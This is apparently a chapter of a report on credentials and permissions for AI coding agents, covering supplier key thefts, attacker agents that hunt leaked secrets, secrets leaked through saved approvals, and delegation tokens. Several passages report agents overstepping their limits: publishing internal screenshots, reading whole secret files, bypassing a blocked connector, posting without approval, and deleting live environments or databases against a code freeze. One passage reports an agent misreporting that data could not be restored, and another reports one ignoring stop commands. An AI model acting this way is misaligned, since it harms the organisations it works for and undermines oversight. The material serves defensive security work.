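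None of this happened, because the code contained a syntax error. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had not changed any customer's systems. The company revoked the token, released version 1.85.0 and told users to remove the old version. In its notice, AWS attributed the outcome to the attacker's mistake and mentioned no safeguard that would have stopped the code if it had worked.

### Keys held by the supplier

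An organisation can secure its developers' machines and still have keys stolen from a supplier that stores them. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a Console service that stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and uses them to forward the team's requests. Developers never handle the keys, so the keys stay off their laptops, but one service holds the keys of many customers.

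On 17 October 2026, OpenCode confirmed that someone had broken into Console the night before. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* quotes the company's post and its email to affected users, several of whom made the email public. According to the post, the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers. The email described unauthorised access to "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning" and warned that stored provider keys might have been exposed. Co-founder Dax Raad said the breach did not involve the coding agent itself.

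Developers then reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and in several cases more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised, and OpenAI returned credits the attackers had used. OpenCode called the incident a "distillation attack", in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. Some experts doubted this, because nobody had shown what the attackers used the keys for.

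The reported harm was financial, since a model provider's key mainly lets its holder run models at the owner's expense. But those runs can also support other attacks. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports AWS's finding that one group used stolen AI model keys to pay for its search for more credentials.

A stolen connector token can give an attacker access to the customer's own systems. Context.ai's *Security Update* (April 2026) disclosed an incident affecting its AI workspace for writing documents and presentations. According to Trend Micro, an attacker used a stolen token to enter the Google Workspace account of an employee at Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and began listing customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain keys. Trend Micro says the companies' own statements confirm these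 steps, but that the alleged sale of Vercel's data is unverified. Context.ai's product was not a coding tool, but coding agents' connectors often rely on the same kind of token.

Suppliers also hold the certificates that identify their software as genuine. On 31 March 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used programming library, and one of OpenAI's build workflows downloaded and ran the malicious version. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) reports that the workflow had access to the certificate for signing OpenAI's Mac applications, including Codex. An attacker who stole that certificate could have made malware look like an official copy of Codex.

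OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate and found no misuse, but still decided to revoke it on 8 May. It traced the problem to a workflow that accepted new releases of outside components without pinning an exact version or waiting until a release had been out for some time. The TanStack attack then affected OpenAI too, and the company announced that it would replace its certificate again and revoke the old one on 12 June. Customers had to update their applications each time, although OpenAI had found no sign that anyone had tampered with the applications.

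### How far one key reaches

Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the damage that a compromised credential, machine or component can cause before someone stops it. A credential's blast radius depends on which resources it gives access to, what it allows there, and how long it keeps working.

Suppose a company has 400 repositories and an agent that upgrades outdated libraries. The company could give the agent one permanent key for all the repositories, or a new key for each job that covers one repository and expires after an hour. Suppose a thief then copies the key and nobody notices for 30 days.

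| | Permanent key for the organisation | One-hour key for one repository |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories the thief can copy or change | 400 | 1 |
| Time the thief can use the key | 720 hours | At most 1 hour |
| Someone finds the key in an old file two years later | It works unless someone has revoked it | It has expired |
| Work after the theft | Replace the key in every program that uses it, and check 400 repositories | Check one repository and anything it releases |

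Multiplying repositories by hours gives 288,000 for the permanent key and at most 1 for the other. This overstates the practical difference, because a thief may need only a few minutes to copy everything of value. The calculation also gives every repository equal weight, though some are more important than others.

Attackers who compromised one Nx repository were able to publish packages that people install about 6 million times a week. They first obtained a token for the repository that held Nx's code. The token gave them write access because the repository still had an old GitHub default. GitHub had changed the default to read-only in February 2023, but only for new repositories. The attackers then used their write access to obtain the npm publishing token through the build pipeline. Strumpflohner says the company's "one critical mistake" was that anyone who got into the repository could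 publish. Nx has since stopped using stored publishing tokens and requires a person to approve each release.

A one-hour key to that repository might have been enough for the same attack. An organisation therefore has to consider both the repositories a key can access and what their pipelines can release. Short-lived keys also help less when the attacker controls the machine or workflow that requests them, because the attacker can request another.

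Expiry matters most when a key has been stolen and nobody cancels it. In mid-May 2026, someone used stolen secrets from Microsoft's build pipelines to publish malicious packages. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that Microsoft seems never to have replaced those secrets, and that the same attacker apparently used them again to compromise 73 repositories in four of Microsoft's GitHub organisations. If this account, which relies on the security firm Cloudsmith and the malware-analysis site OpenSourceMalware, is right, keys that expired within an hour would have been useless by the second attack.

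### Five minutes from search to key store

Attackers now use their own AI agents to look for credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who searched GitHub for application secrets, which developers sometimes publish by accident. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents plan and carry out security tests. The agents then logged in as the applications and took further actions inside the organisations that owned them.

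Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* describes an agent that began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing keys and passwords, five minutes after it started searching GitHub. When some of its requests failed, the agent corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later. Because a single leaked secret can lead to many others in this way, a list of that secret's own permissions would understate the damage an attacker could do with it. The article presents the case from the perspective of GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials.

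Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes is the time for one observed case, not an average. The accounts disagree about the software. GitGuardian connects the intrusion to ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general.

The measurement began when the agent started searching, not when the secret became public. The secret could have been on GitHub for a day or for years. GitGuardian argues that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed, but the measurement shows only how fast an agent can act once it starts searching.

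Other reported times vary widely. The FBI described intrusions that went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to Help Net Security. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that Google's researchers saw attackers get from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. The researchers considered the current use of these tools unsophisticated but effective. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) similarly describes attackers who use the framework to speed up work they were already doing.

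GitGuardian tested the search step by itself. It hid nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some in current files and others in old versions or side branches. It then gave the repository to a version of ARTEX with no dedicated tool for finding secrets. In some prompts it asked for exposed secrets, and in others only for a general security assessment.

The agent found eight of the nine credentials in every run where it investigated. It began looking for credentials within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt had not mentioned them. One of the keys it found had been deleted in the next change after a developer added it. The model refused to use any of the keys, so the test does not measure how often an agent can use the keys it finds to break into a system.

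An attacker who finds old secrets could still use many of them. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. An attacker who logs in with one looks like the application that normally uses it, and Help Net Security notes that alarms designed for failed logins don't go off.

Microsoft's case and GitGuardian's test are relevant to coding agents because those tools read, store and use the same kind of keys, although neither involved an attack on a company's own coding agent. If keys expired after an hour, most old leaks would be useless, but an intrusion as fast as the one in Microsoft's case would take only about five minutes. If an attacker finds a key while it still works, the organisation has to rely on the key having limited access.

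## What goes wrong when nobody attacks?

Some of the keys publicly visible on GitHub are there because a coding tool saved them in a file that someone later published. Nobody had planted an instruction or broken into the tool. Agents doing ordinary work have also posted internal screenshots publicly and deleted live data.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so these cases are a fair test of the principle. Narrower permissions would have prevented some of the harm. In other cases, the agent needed the access it had, or an employee bypassed the limit.

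### How a saved approval comes to contain a password

Unless it is in auto mode, Claude Code asks for approval before running most shell commands. A developer who is tired of the prompts can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a standing approval in `.claude/settings.local.json` inside the project folder. menow.fr's *Claude Code* explains that the saved rule can be a pattern that covers many similar commands or one exact command. An exact rule stores the full command, including any password in it.

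Suppose the invoicing developer's agent needs to look up an order in the test database. It proposes a command that starts with `PGPASSWORD=` and the password, followed by the database program's name and the query. She approves the command permanently, which saves the password in the project folder as plain text. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives a similar example, in which a rule containing an access token is directly below a harmless one that lets the agent run the project's tests.

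The exact rule is narrower than a pattern because it allows only one command. A pattern for the database program would keep the password out of the file, as long as the fixed part of the pattern didn't include it. But it would also let the agent run any query without asking, including one that deletes a table. Apiiro, an application security company that studied these files, recommends using patterns and putting secrets in environment variables, so that a command contains only the variable's name. With a variable, the developer can keep the exact rule without storing the password in the file.

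When Claude Code first creates the file, it adds the file's name to a list of files that Git, the system that records a project's versions, should ignore. The list is stored on the developer's computer and is not copied with the project. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the list does not protect the file on another machine, in a folder that becomes a repository later, or if someone has already committed the file.

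### Apiiro's search of public GitHub

Between 1 and 3 November 2026, Apiiro searched public GitHub for this settings file and found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that 1,122 of the copies, about 1.1%, held at least one secret, for a total of 1,379 distinct secrets. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database, and 43 were SSH logins for public servers, some including the root password, which gives control of the whole machine.

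Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro also counted 63 organisations, including student groups and established vendors. One had exposed the owner's password for the database behind a medical-records app. Another, a database vendor, had published a cloud key with management access.

Apiiro's larger figure, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, comes from a wider search that also covered older versions of the settings file, a second settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of agents' sessions. Some of those secrets may therefore be unrelated to a "don't ask again" click.

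Apiiro did not try any of the credentials. It classified them by their format and the surrounding text, so the totals may include expired keys and dummy values. One organisation that it notified confirmed that its key had worked. GitGuardian published a separate count on 9 November that does include testing, which Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) sets beside Apiiro's:

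| | Apiiro, settings file only | Apiiro, wider search | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Copies public on 1–3 November 2026 | Also older versions, shared settings and transcripts | Everything pushed to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 |
| Distinct secrets | 1,379 | 2,539 | 31,088 |
| Repositories or files | 1,122 files | 1,994 repositories | 23,276 repositories |
| Known to work | One, confirmed by its owner | No further figure | 5,343 when GitGuardian detected them |

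About one in six of the credentials GitGuardian found worked at the time. GitGuardian also reports that monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and had fallen to 959 by October, but says it does not know why. The leak was apparently already shrinking when Apiiro drew attention to it, though the old files were still readable.

Organisations often rely on scanners to catch secrets before or after publication. Apiiro ran two popular ones over the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, about half, and TruffleHog flagged 643. Neither flagged the remaining 215 files (19%). These scanners look for recognisable formats, such as the prefix that a cloud provider puts on all its keys, so they can miss a password typed after `PGPASSWORD=`, which can be an ordinary word. The miss rate depends on Apiiro having classified the files correctly, and some of the 215 may hold no real secret.

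Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied in an online forum that developers must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code excludes the file from Git whenever it creates one. But GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 appearances of leaked secrets and found every secret in a rule of exactly the form that the approval prompt writes, which suggests that developers did not create the files by hand.

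Apiiro also found that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude was named as a co-author of a commit that changed the file. The label shows that the tool took part in the commit, but not whether a person or the agent chose to include the file. The gaps in the exclusion list could explain much of the disagreement, since a file that Claude Code created and excluded on one machine can still be published from another.

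Cherny said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the leaks. He recommended auto mode instead of saved rules, then agreed with a reader who pointed out that the same exposure could happen there. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Anthropic's current models and attributed it to the Claude Code program, so a better model would not necessarily fix it.

Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025. In an account published by ironPeak, a developer describes approving commands after glancing at them for half a second, and noticing only later that the settings file was in a repository with secrets in it. Even people who studied these files could overlook the risk. The security company UpGuard analysed 18,470 of them to see which permissions developers grant, and stated that such files do not contain credentials. By Apiiro's count, nearly 99% of such files contain none, which may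 be why so few people checked.

The file also ends up outside GitHub. Lakera's *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys* describes a scan of about 46,500 npm packages that found the file in 428 of them, with credentials in 33 of the files. GitGuardian found 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, a site where people distribute packaged software. A single token for the web-services company Cloudflare appeared in 559 versions of one image. Deleting the file from a repository leaves these copies in place, so Apiiro advises replacing every credential first and cleaning up afterwards.

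None of these counts shows how often people working without an agent would have leaked the same secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) comes closer. It finds that commits co-authored by Claude Code leak secrets at about twice the rate of public GitHub commits overall. The comparison does not isolate the tool's effect, because people who use Claude Code may differ from other developers in experience or the kind of project they publish. GitGuardian itself says the human factor remains critical.

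Narrower permissions for the agent would have done little to prevent this leak. The agent needed a login to query the database, and the leak came from where the program stored it afterwards. But a login with narrower access would have made the leak less serious, because someone who finds the password for a read-only account on one test database can do far less with it than with the owner's password.

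### Screenshots in public repositories

Developers often ask an agent to change how a page looks and to show reviewers the result. A person can attach a picture to a pull request on GitHub's website, but agents usually work through GitHub's command-line program, which had no way to attach pictures until September 2026. *PixelLeak*, a report published on 29 September by Glow, which sells software for securing employees' computers, describes how some agents instead put the pictures in a public repository, where reviewers and anyone else could see them.

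Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations, in more than 900 repositories. At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots that showed a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. In 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a security team that audited only the company's GitHub organisation would not have found them.

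The practice could also spread between agents. At a software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a "skill", instructions that an agent reuses on later tasks. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

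Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory with Claude Code and the model Opus 5. The user asked for a new header colour in a version of Minesweeper, stored in a private repository, and wanted to see the result. GitHub fetches the pictures in a pull request's description without logging in, so pictures stored in a private repository appear broken. The agent also had to keep everything except the game's one file out of the repository. It therefore created a second, public repository for the screenshots.

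In the reasoning that Glow published from this run, the agent mentions that the first repository is private, but only as an obstacle to displaying the pictures. It never asks whether the pictures should be private too. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what caused its behaviour, but it is clear that nobody had attacked the agent and that it published internal material to complete its task.

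Glow does not say how many times it ran the test, so the test does not show how often this happens. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) points out that Glow also has not published how it found or counted the images in public repositories, or said whether any outsider downloaded them.

It is also unclear how many of the images became public because an agent chose to publish them. Around a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for reviews. Glow says agents found and used this tool by themselves at several large organisations. At others, a developer may have installed it knowing what it did.

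A narrower token would probably have prevented the leak in Glow's test. Changing a header's colour doesn't require permission to create public repositories, and GitHub would have blocked the agent from creating one with a token that covered only the project's own repository. But the developer's login can also create repositories in a personal account that the company does not administer, so to enforce this limit the company has to control which credentials the agent can use on the laptop. Even then, an agent with internet access might upload the pictures to another site.

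GitHub has since removed the reason for the workaround. Version 2.99.0 of its command-line program, released on 1 September, can attach files to a pull request if the user has write permission for the repository, though not on GitHub Enterprise Server. Glow also recommends that security teams configure agents not to work unattended, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*. A developer who had to approve the creation of a public repository could ask why the task needed one.

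According to Glow, the user in its test had not mentioned publishing. Even an explicit instruction not to publish may not prevent it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model it had deployed internally had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. The model could not have done so from an account without permission to post publicly.

### A file with one useful line

Secrets can also leave a company when an agent reads them and sends them to the model's provider. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two incidents that NordLayer, a security company, reported finding through its monitoring product, AI Scout.

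In the first case, a quality assurance engineer told a coding assistant to review proposed changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file that held an access token for GitLab, where the code was stored. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an outside AI service.

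Later the assistant worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It kept looking for the token and printed all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. Apiiro's advice to keep secrets in environment variables keeps them out of saved commands, but it would not have helped here, because an agent that can run any command can also list every variable.

The assistant then wrote that it had leaked secrets and rightly recommended replacing them. TechRadar's account mentions no misuse of the credentials. The harm from the disclosure depends partly on how the AI service stores and protects what it receives.

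Narrower access would have prevented most of this exposure while barely hindering the work. The review needed one token and none of the production passwords. If the company had kept the token in a separate file, the assistant could have read that file ten times without disclosing anything else. The company would also have had to keep other secrets out of the session's environment variables. Otherwise, the first missing file could have led to the same result.

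In NordLayer's second incident, a limit on an assistant's access failed. An employee wanted the assistant to retrieve information from Confluence, the company's documentation platform, but the company's MCP connector appeared to block those pages. The employee asked whether an API token, a key that lets programs call the platform directly, would give access instead. The assistant confirmed that the token worked.

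The employee suggested the route, although TechRadar describes this as an agent bypassing corporate restrictions. The company had restricted the connector but left open another path to the same pages. Restricting the connector further would not have closed that path. To do that, the company would have had to control who could create API tokens and what those tokens allowed. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer said that security controls "only ever cover the cases someone foresaw", and TechRadar's article suggests offering employees an approved route so they have less reason to look for their own.

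### A wrong answer at Meta

An agent can contribute to a disclosure without accessing the data itself. In early 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. Futurism, drawing on reports by The Information and The Verge, says that the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the answer, which contained inaccurate information. Engineers could then see sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to view for almost two hours.

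Meta classed the incident as "SEV1", the second-highest level on its severity scale. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data and the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson added that the employee who acted on the answer knew it came from a bot and could have prevented the incident with other checks.

If the agent had been able to draft answers but not post them, the engineer would have had to read this one first, and might have caught the mistake or posted it anyway. The change that exposed the data depended on the second employee's permissions, which a limit on the agent would not have changed. Requiring another person to approve any change that opens user data to more staff would have addressed the harm more directly, wherever the advice came from.

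### Amazon's outages

Permissions limit destruction more directly than they limit disclosure, because a system can block a command to delete something. Futurism reports that erroneous changes by Amazon's in-house coding tool caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services in 2025, and that in one case the tool deleted an entire environment.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes in December 2025, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. A service that customers use to examine their cloud costs was disrupted for 13 hours.

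Amazon publicly disputed the report. It acknowledged the December interruption but said that user error caused it and that it affected one service in one region. The engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. Amazon denied that a second outage had affected AWS, and the public evidence for that outage is weak.

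Amazon's explanation of the December outage doesn't rule out a bad decision by the agent. The role's permissions allowed the agent to delete the environment, but the agent still chose to do it. An engineer with the same role might not have. Deleting and rebuilding is a reasonable way to repair a private test system but a poor way to repair a service that customers are using. No published evidence shows how often people at Amazon make that mistake with the same permissions.

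Amazon blamed the outage on excessive access, which by its account narrower permissions would have prevented. It responded by requiring a colleague's review for access to production, the systems that serve customers. Other organisations can learn from this to limit access without deciding whether the tool or the engineer was at fault. Futurism also reports that Amazon's leaders said in a March meeting that changes made with generative AI were disrupting the company's retail business, and promised more oversight of such changes.

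### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose service lets people create and run software in a browser. Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, posted about the work on the social network X over several days. He reported that he had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission, but that it ran commands that emptied the application's live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

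The agent then told him that he could not restore the data. This was wrong, and he recovered the records by rolling back the database. An agent's account of its own mistake may be as unreliable as the work that led to it, so an organisation needs logs and backups that don't depend on what the agent reports.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. Lemkin's freeze had been an instruction, and the agent's database connection still allowed deletion while it was in force. Both measures replace instructions with limits that the software enforces.

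With separate databases, the same commands would have emptied a development copy and left the live records alone. The credentials have to be separate too, since an agent that finds the production password can still connect. Someone eventually has to apply the agent's changes to the live database, and some of those changes legitimately remove columns or tables. Permissions that forbid all deletion would block those changes, so the owner needs a person's review or a recent backup for that step.

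An agent can ignore a command to stop, just as it can ignore an instruction not to start. Summer Yue, whom Futurism describes as Meta's director of AI safety, wrote in early 2026 that an agent called OpenClaw had nearly emptied her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. She had given it control of her personal computer as an experiment. If the agent had been permitted to read and label messages but not delete them, the inbox would have been safe even when it ignored her.

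## How does an organisation know whose permissions a tool is using?

Stopping an agent from deleting email is fairly simple when one person owns the inbox. A company that wants to set a similar limit first has to find out which accounts the agent uses and what each one is allowed to do. The agent may use several accounts, and the company's records of their permissions may be out of date.

When the invoicing developer's agent pushes a branch, it uses her SSH key, so the code host logs her name. The tests might log in to a database with a password her whole team shares, and the database would log "test_user". The connector to the issue tracker might use a token from her account or one an administrator set up for everybody. A single bug fix can therefore appear in three logs under three names, and the agent's name may not be in any of them.

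### From a person to a resource

Most large organisations grant permissions through groups, such as "payments engineers", rather than to people one at a time. Each group has one or more roles. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "reader of production logs", and each permission applies to a resource, which might be a repository, a database or a server. To decide whether an engineer may open a file, a system looks up her groups, then those groups' roles, then the resources those roles cover.

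Granting permissions through groups saves a lot of work, because a new engineer gets the same permissions as her colleagues as soon as someone adds her to their group. But the person who adds her may see only the group's name and have little idea how many systems membership lets her use.

Groups can also contain other groups. Suppose 30 payments engineers help out in emergencies, and an administrator adds their whole group to "incident responders", which can access 12 systems. That one edit gives each engineer access to all 12. Anyone who later checks an engineer's direct memberships will see "payments engineers" but not "incident responders".

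### How the records go out of date

When people change jobs, their permissions don't always change too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, describes a protocol called SCIM that many companies use to address this. SCIM updates people's access from the human resources system when they join, move or leave, but it can only update the access it manages. An engineer whom a colleague added to a group by hand to meet a deadline may still be in that group long after she has changed jobs.

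Exceptions last for similar reasons. An administrator might give a contractor direct access to a database for a weekend's work and forget to set an end date. When the person who wrote a program leaves, nobody may know whether deleting its service account would break something, so the account stays.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats these as old problems that agents make worse. Its August 2026 post *Back to the Future* lists "entitlements creep", old technology and poor implementation among the reasons that access remains too broad. It warns that an agent with a broad instruction may try many routes to its goal, and may come across orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody is responsible for them.

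Agents also add their own entries to the records. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes some of the resulting risks, as listed by the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group. One is an identity that remains after someone shuts down its agent. Another is "identity drift", in which an agent becomes more capable while its authorisation stays the same. For example, a company might give the agent that upgrades its libraries overnight a new model and two more connectors, but never reconsider the agent's permission to write to 200 repositories.

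The best measurement so far of this kind of decay concerns keys and comes from a vendor. GitGuardian retested old leaked secrets and found that most still worked years later. A company can measure its own excess permissions by comparing those each account holds with those it has used in, say, the past 90 days. Some unused permissions may still be necessary, because an engineer may need them only in emergencies or once a year.

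### An engineer who changes team

In a hypothetical example, an engineer named Ruth moves from the payments team to the search team in March. The human resources system moves her from the "payments engineers" group to "search engineers". It leaves her in "refunds on call" because a colleague added her to that group by hand two years earlier. "Refunds on call" belongs to "incident responders", whose members can read the payment system's production logs.

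| Ruth's membership in June | How she got it | What it opens | Needed for search work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engineers | Human resources system | Search code and test servers | Yes |
| Refunds on call | A colleague, by hand | Refund code | No |
| Incident responders | Through "refunds on call" | Production payment logs | No |

A colleague reports that searches for refunded orders return nothing. Ruth asks her coding agent, which runs under her login, to find the cause. The agent reads the search code, then looks for a refunded order to test with. It finds that it can open the payment logs and copies ten real refunds, including the customers' names, into a test file. Ruth sees that the test passes and opens a pull request, which all 40 people on the search team can read.

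Every access check worked as configured. The old membership had done no harm until then because Ruth had no reason to open the payment logs and had probably forgotten that she could. Neither of these things limited the agent's search. Ruth could have made the same mistake by hand, and on another run the agent might have invented a test order instead. Removing the old membership would have prevented the disclosure whether Ruth or the agent made the mistake.

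Her managers may have had a good reason to leave the access in place, since someone's former team often needs their help for a few weeks after they move. A 60-day end date, set when she changed teams, would have allowed for this and removed the access in May.

The payments team later notices that someone read the ten refunds. Its log lists Ruth, who truthfully says she has never opened those records. To find out what happened, the company needs to know whether a person or a program used her permissions.

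### Three identities for one agent

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user from agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event, and recommends limiting the first kind to the user's own permissions. A company can let an agent that acts for a user log in as that user, give it a shared service account, or give it its own identity and record whom it is acting for. The table applies these choices to Ruth's agent.

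| Identity | Permissions that count in the access check | Name in the log | What the company can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's own login | Ruth's | Ruth | Her session or key, which interrupts her own work too |
| Shared service account | The account's, whoever made the request | The account | The account's key, which stops every program that uses it |
| The agent's own identity, with delegation | Ruth's, within the limits set for the agent | Ruth and the agent | The agent's authority to act for Ruth |

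**The person's own login** needs no preparation, and coding agents on laptops usually use it. NIST objects that this lets an agent impersonate the user and undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show who did something so that they cannot credibly deny it. South similarly finds that logs often do not distinguish an agent's actions from the user's.

Other traces may help an investigator. Ruth's laptop may hold a transcript of the session, and some tools name themselves as co-author of a commit. But a developer can remove the co-author line, and the access check doesn't use it. OpenAI's Windows sandbox runs Codex's commands under a separate account, but this separates the agent from the user only on that machine. If the agent used Ruth's key to log in to another system, that system would record her name.

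**A shared service account** separates the program's actions from Ruth's, but the log may not record that she requested them. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion article, describes an employee who asks a company assistant for access to a dashboard. If the assistant grants it through a shared administrator account, the log shows only that account, not who requested or approved the access.

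The access check doesn't use Ruth's permissions either. If the service account could read every production log, the agent could still find the refunds after an administrator corrected all of her memberships. Giving each agent a separate account would identify the agent, but not the person who asked for the work. This matters less for an overnight job with no user, where a service account is a reasonable choice. When several people send requests through one account, the company also has to decide whose permissions should apply.

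Under **delegation**, the agent acts for a named person and the system records both identities. Microsoft, Okta and others have begun selling systems that register agents and manage their access much as companies manage employees' access. South reported in October 2025 that these systems worked together only to a limited extent. NIST adds that agents running on people's computers are hard to include in a central register, a particular problem for coding agents.

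### Two names in one token

Many connectors get their tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to access a service without handing over a password. An extension to it called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8693, gives a company a way to record delegation. In Ruth's case it could work like this:

1. Ruth logs in to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and receives a token that identifies her.
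2. The agent obtains a token that identifies the agent.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for access to one service.
4. The server checks whether its rules let this agent act for Ruth there. If they do, it issues a new, signed token that names both.
5. The agent presents the new token to the service, which verifies the signature, applies its own rules and logs the two names.

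The contents of the new token might look like this, in simplified form:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "code-host",
  "exp": 1781704800,
  "scope": "search-repo:write",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": { "sub": "search-agent-17" }
}
```

The first line names the issuer, and the second names the service that should accept the token. The third gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 14:00 UTC on 17 June 2026. "Scope" limits the token to one repository. The subject, "sub", is the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" identifies the agent as the acting party.

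This token would have kept Ruth's agent out of the payment logs, because it is valid only for the code host. If the server had issued a token for everything Ruth could open, the agent could still have copied the refunds. The second name would then have helped only afterwards, when the payments team asked who had read them.

RFC 8693 also allows an exchange that produces a token with only the person's name. A company that uses token exchange may therefore still let its agents impersonate people. It should check that the tokens it issues contain the "act" field and that the services receiving them log it.

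Delegation also makes revocation more precise, because an administrator can disable "search-agent-17" and leave Ruth logged in. The server will then refuse to issue new tokens for the agent, but a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept an old one until it expires. South calls prompt revocation a largely unsolved problem and describes the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol that warns services in near real time. The paper also proposes giving an agent a fixed number of operations, which limits the damage it can do if revocation comes late.

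### Where the names get lost

A token that names both a user and her agent identifies them only to the services that receive it. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules cover the agent's connection to the MCP server. The server then has to log in to GitHub, Salesforce or another service, and South reports that developers often wrote their own arrangements for this step. If a server uses one administrator's token for everyone, the final service will log the administrator, even if the first token named Ruth and her agent.

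The agent's name can be unreliable. MCP has allowed programs to register themselves automatically with a server and receive an identifier. This makes it easy to connect new tools, but South points out that the identifier need not be traceable to any developer or organisation. An investigator could then find a separate name for the agent in a log and still be unable to find out whose agent it was.

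Older systems may accept only a simple key. A company can put a gateway in front of such a system to check the detailed token and exchange it for the key. The old system's log will show only the key, so the company also has to keep the gateway's log and be able to match entries between the two.

Agents can also pass parts of a task to other agents. Each agent should receive less authority than the one before, and the last service must be able to verify the whole chain back to the person. With token exchange, each agent requests a narrower token from the authorisation server, which keeps control in one place but takes time. Two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, instead let an agent narrow its own token without contacting the server. Both build on capabilities, the approach Hardy favoured after Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing file. These tokens are faster to pass on but harder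 to cancel, because the server may have no record of the narrower versions.

None of this applies to an agent that clicks through websites in a person's logged-in browser, because the website receives the same session and the same kinds of request as it would from the person. South considers it nearly impossible to tell the agent from the person.

### What the token can't prove about Ruth's intent

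A valid delegation token shows that the authorisation server accepted both identities and that its rules let the agent act for Ruth within the stated scope. It doesn't show that she asked for any particular change. If the agent altered the search code because it followed an instruction planted in an outsider's bug report, the token would still be valid. The log would correctly record that Ruth's agent had made the change under her authority, though she might know nothing about it.

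Even with no outsider involved, her request leaves a lot unspecified. She asked the agent to find out why some searches failed, but didn't say whether it could use real refunds as test data. South contrasts this with ordinary software, where clicking a button or submitting a form records fairly clearly what the user wanted. An agent has to work out the limits of its task from a sentence, a document or a picture.

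Some survey answers may reflect this gap between permission and intent. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites research by SailPoint, an identity-security company, in which 39% of respondents said that agents had accessed unauthorised systems and 33% that they had accessed inappropriate data. If the agents' credentials worked on those systems, the access was "unauthorised" only in the sense that nobody had intended it. The article doesn't give the survey's definition of the word, and the figures are self-reported and may not match respondents' logs.

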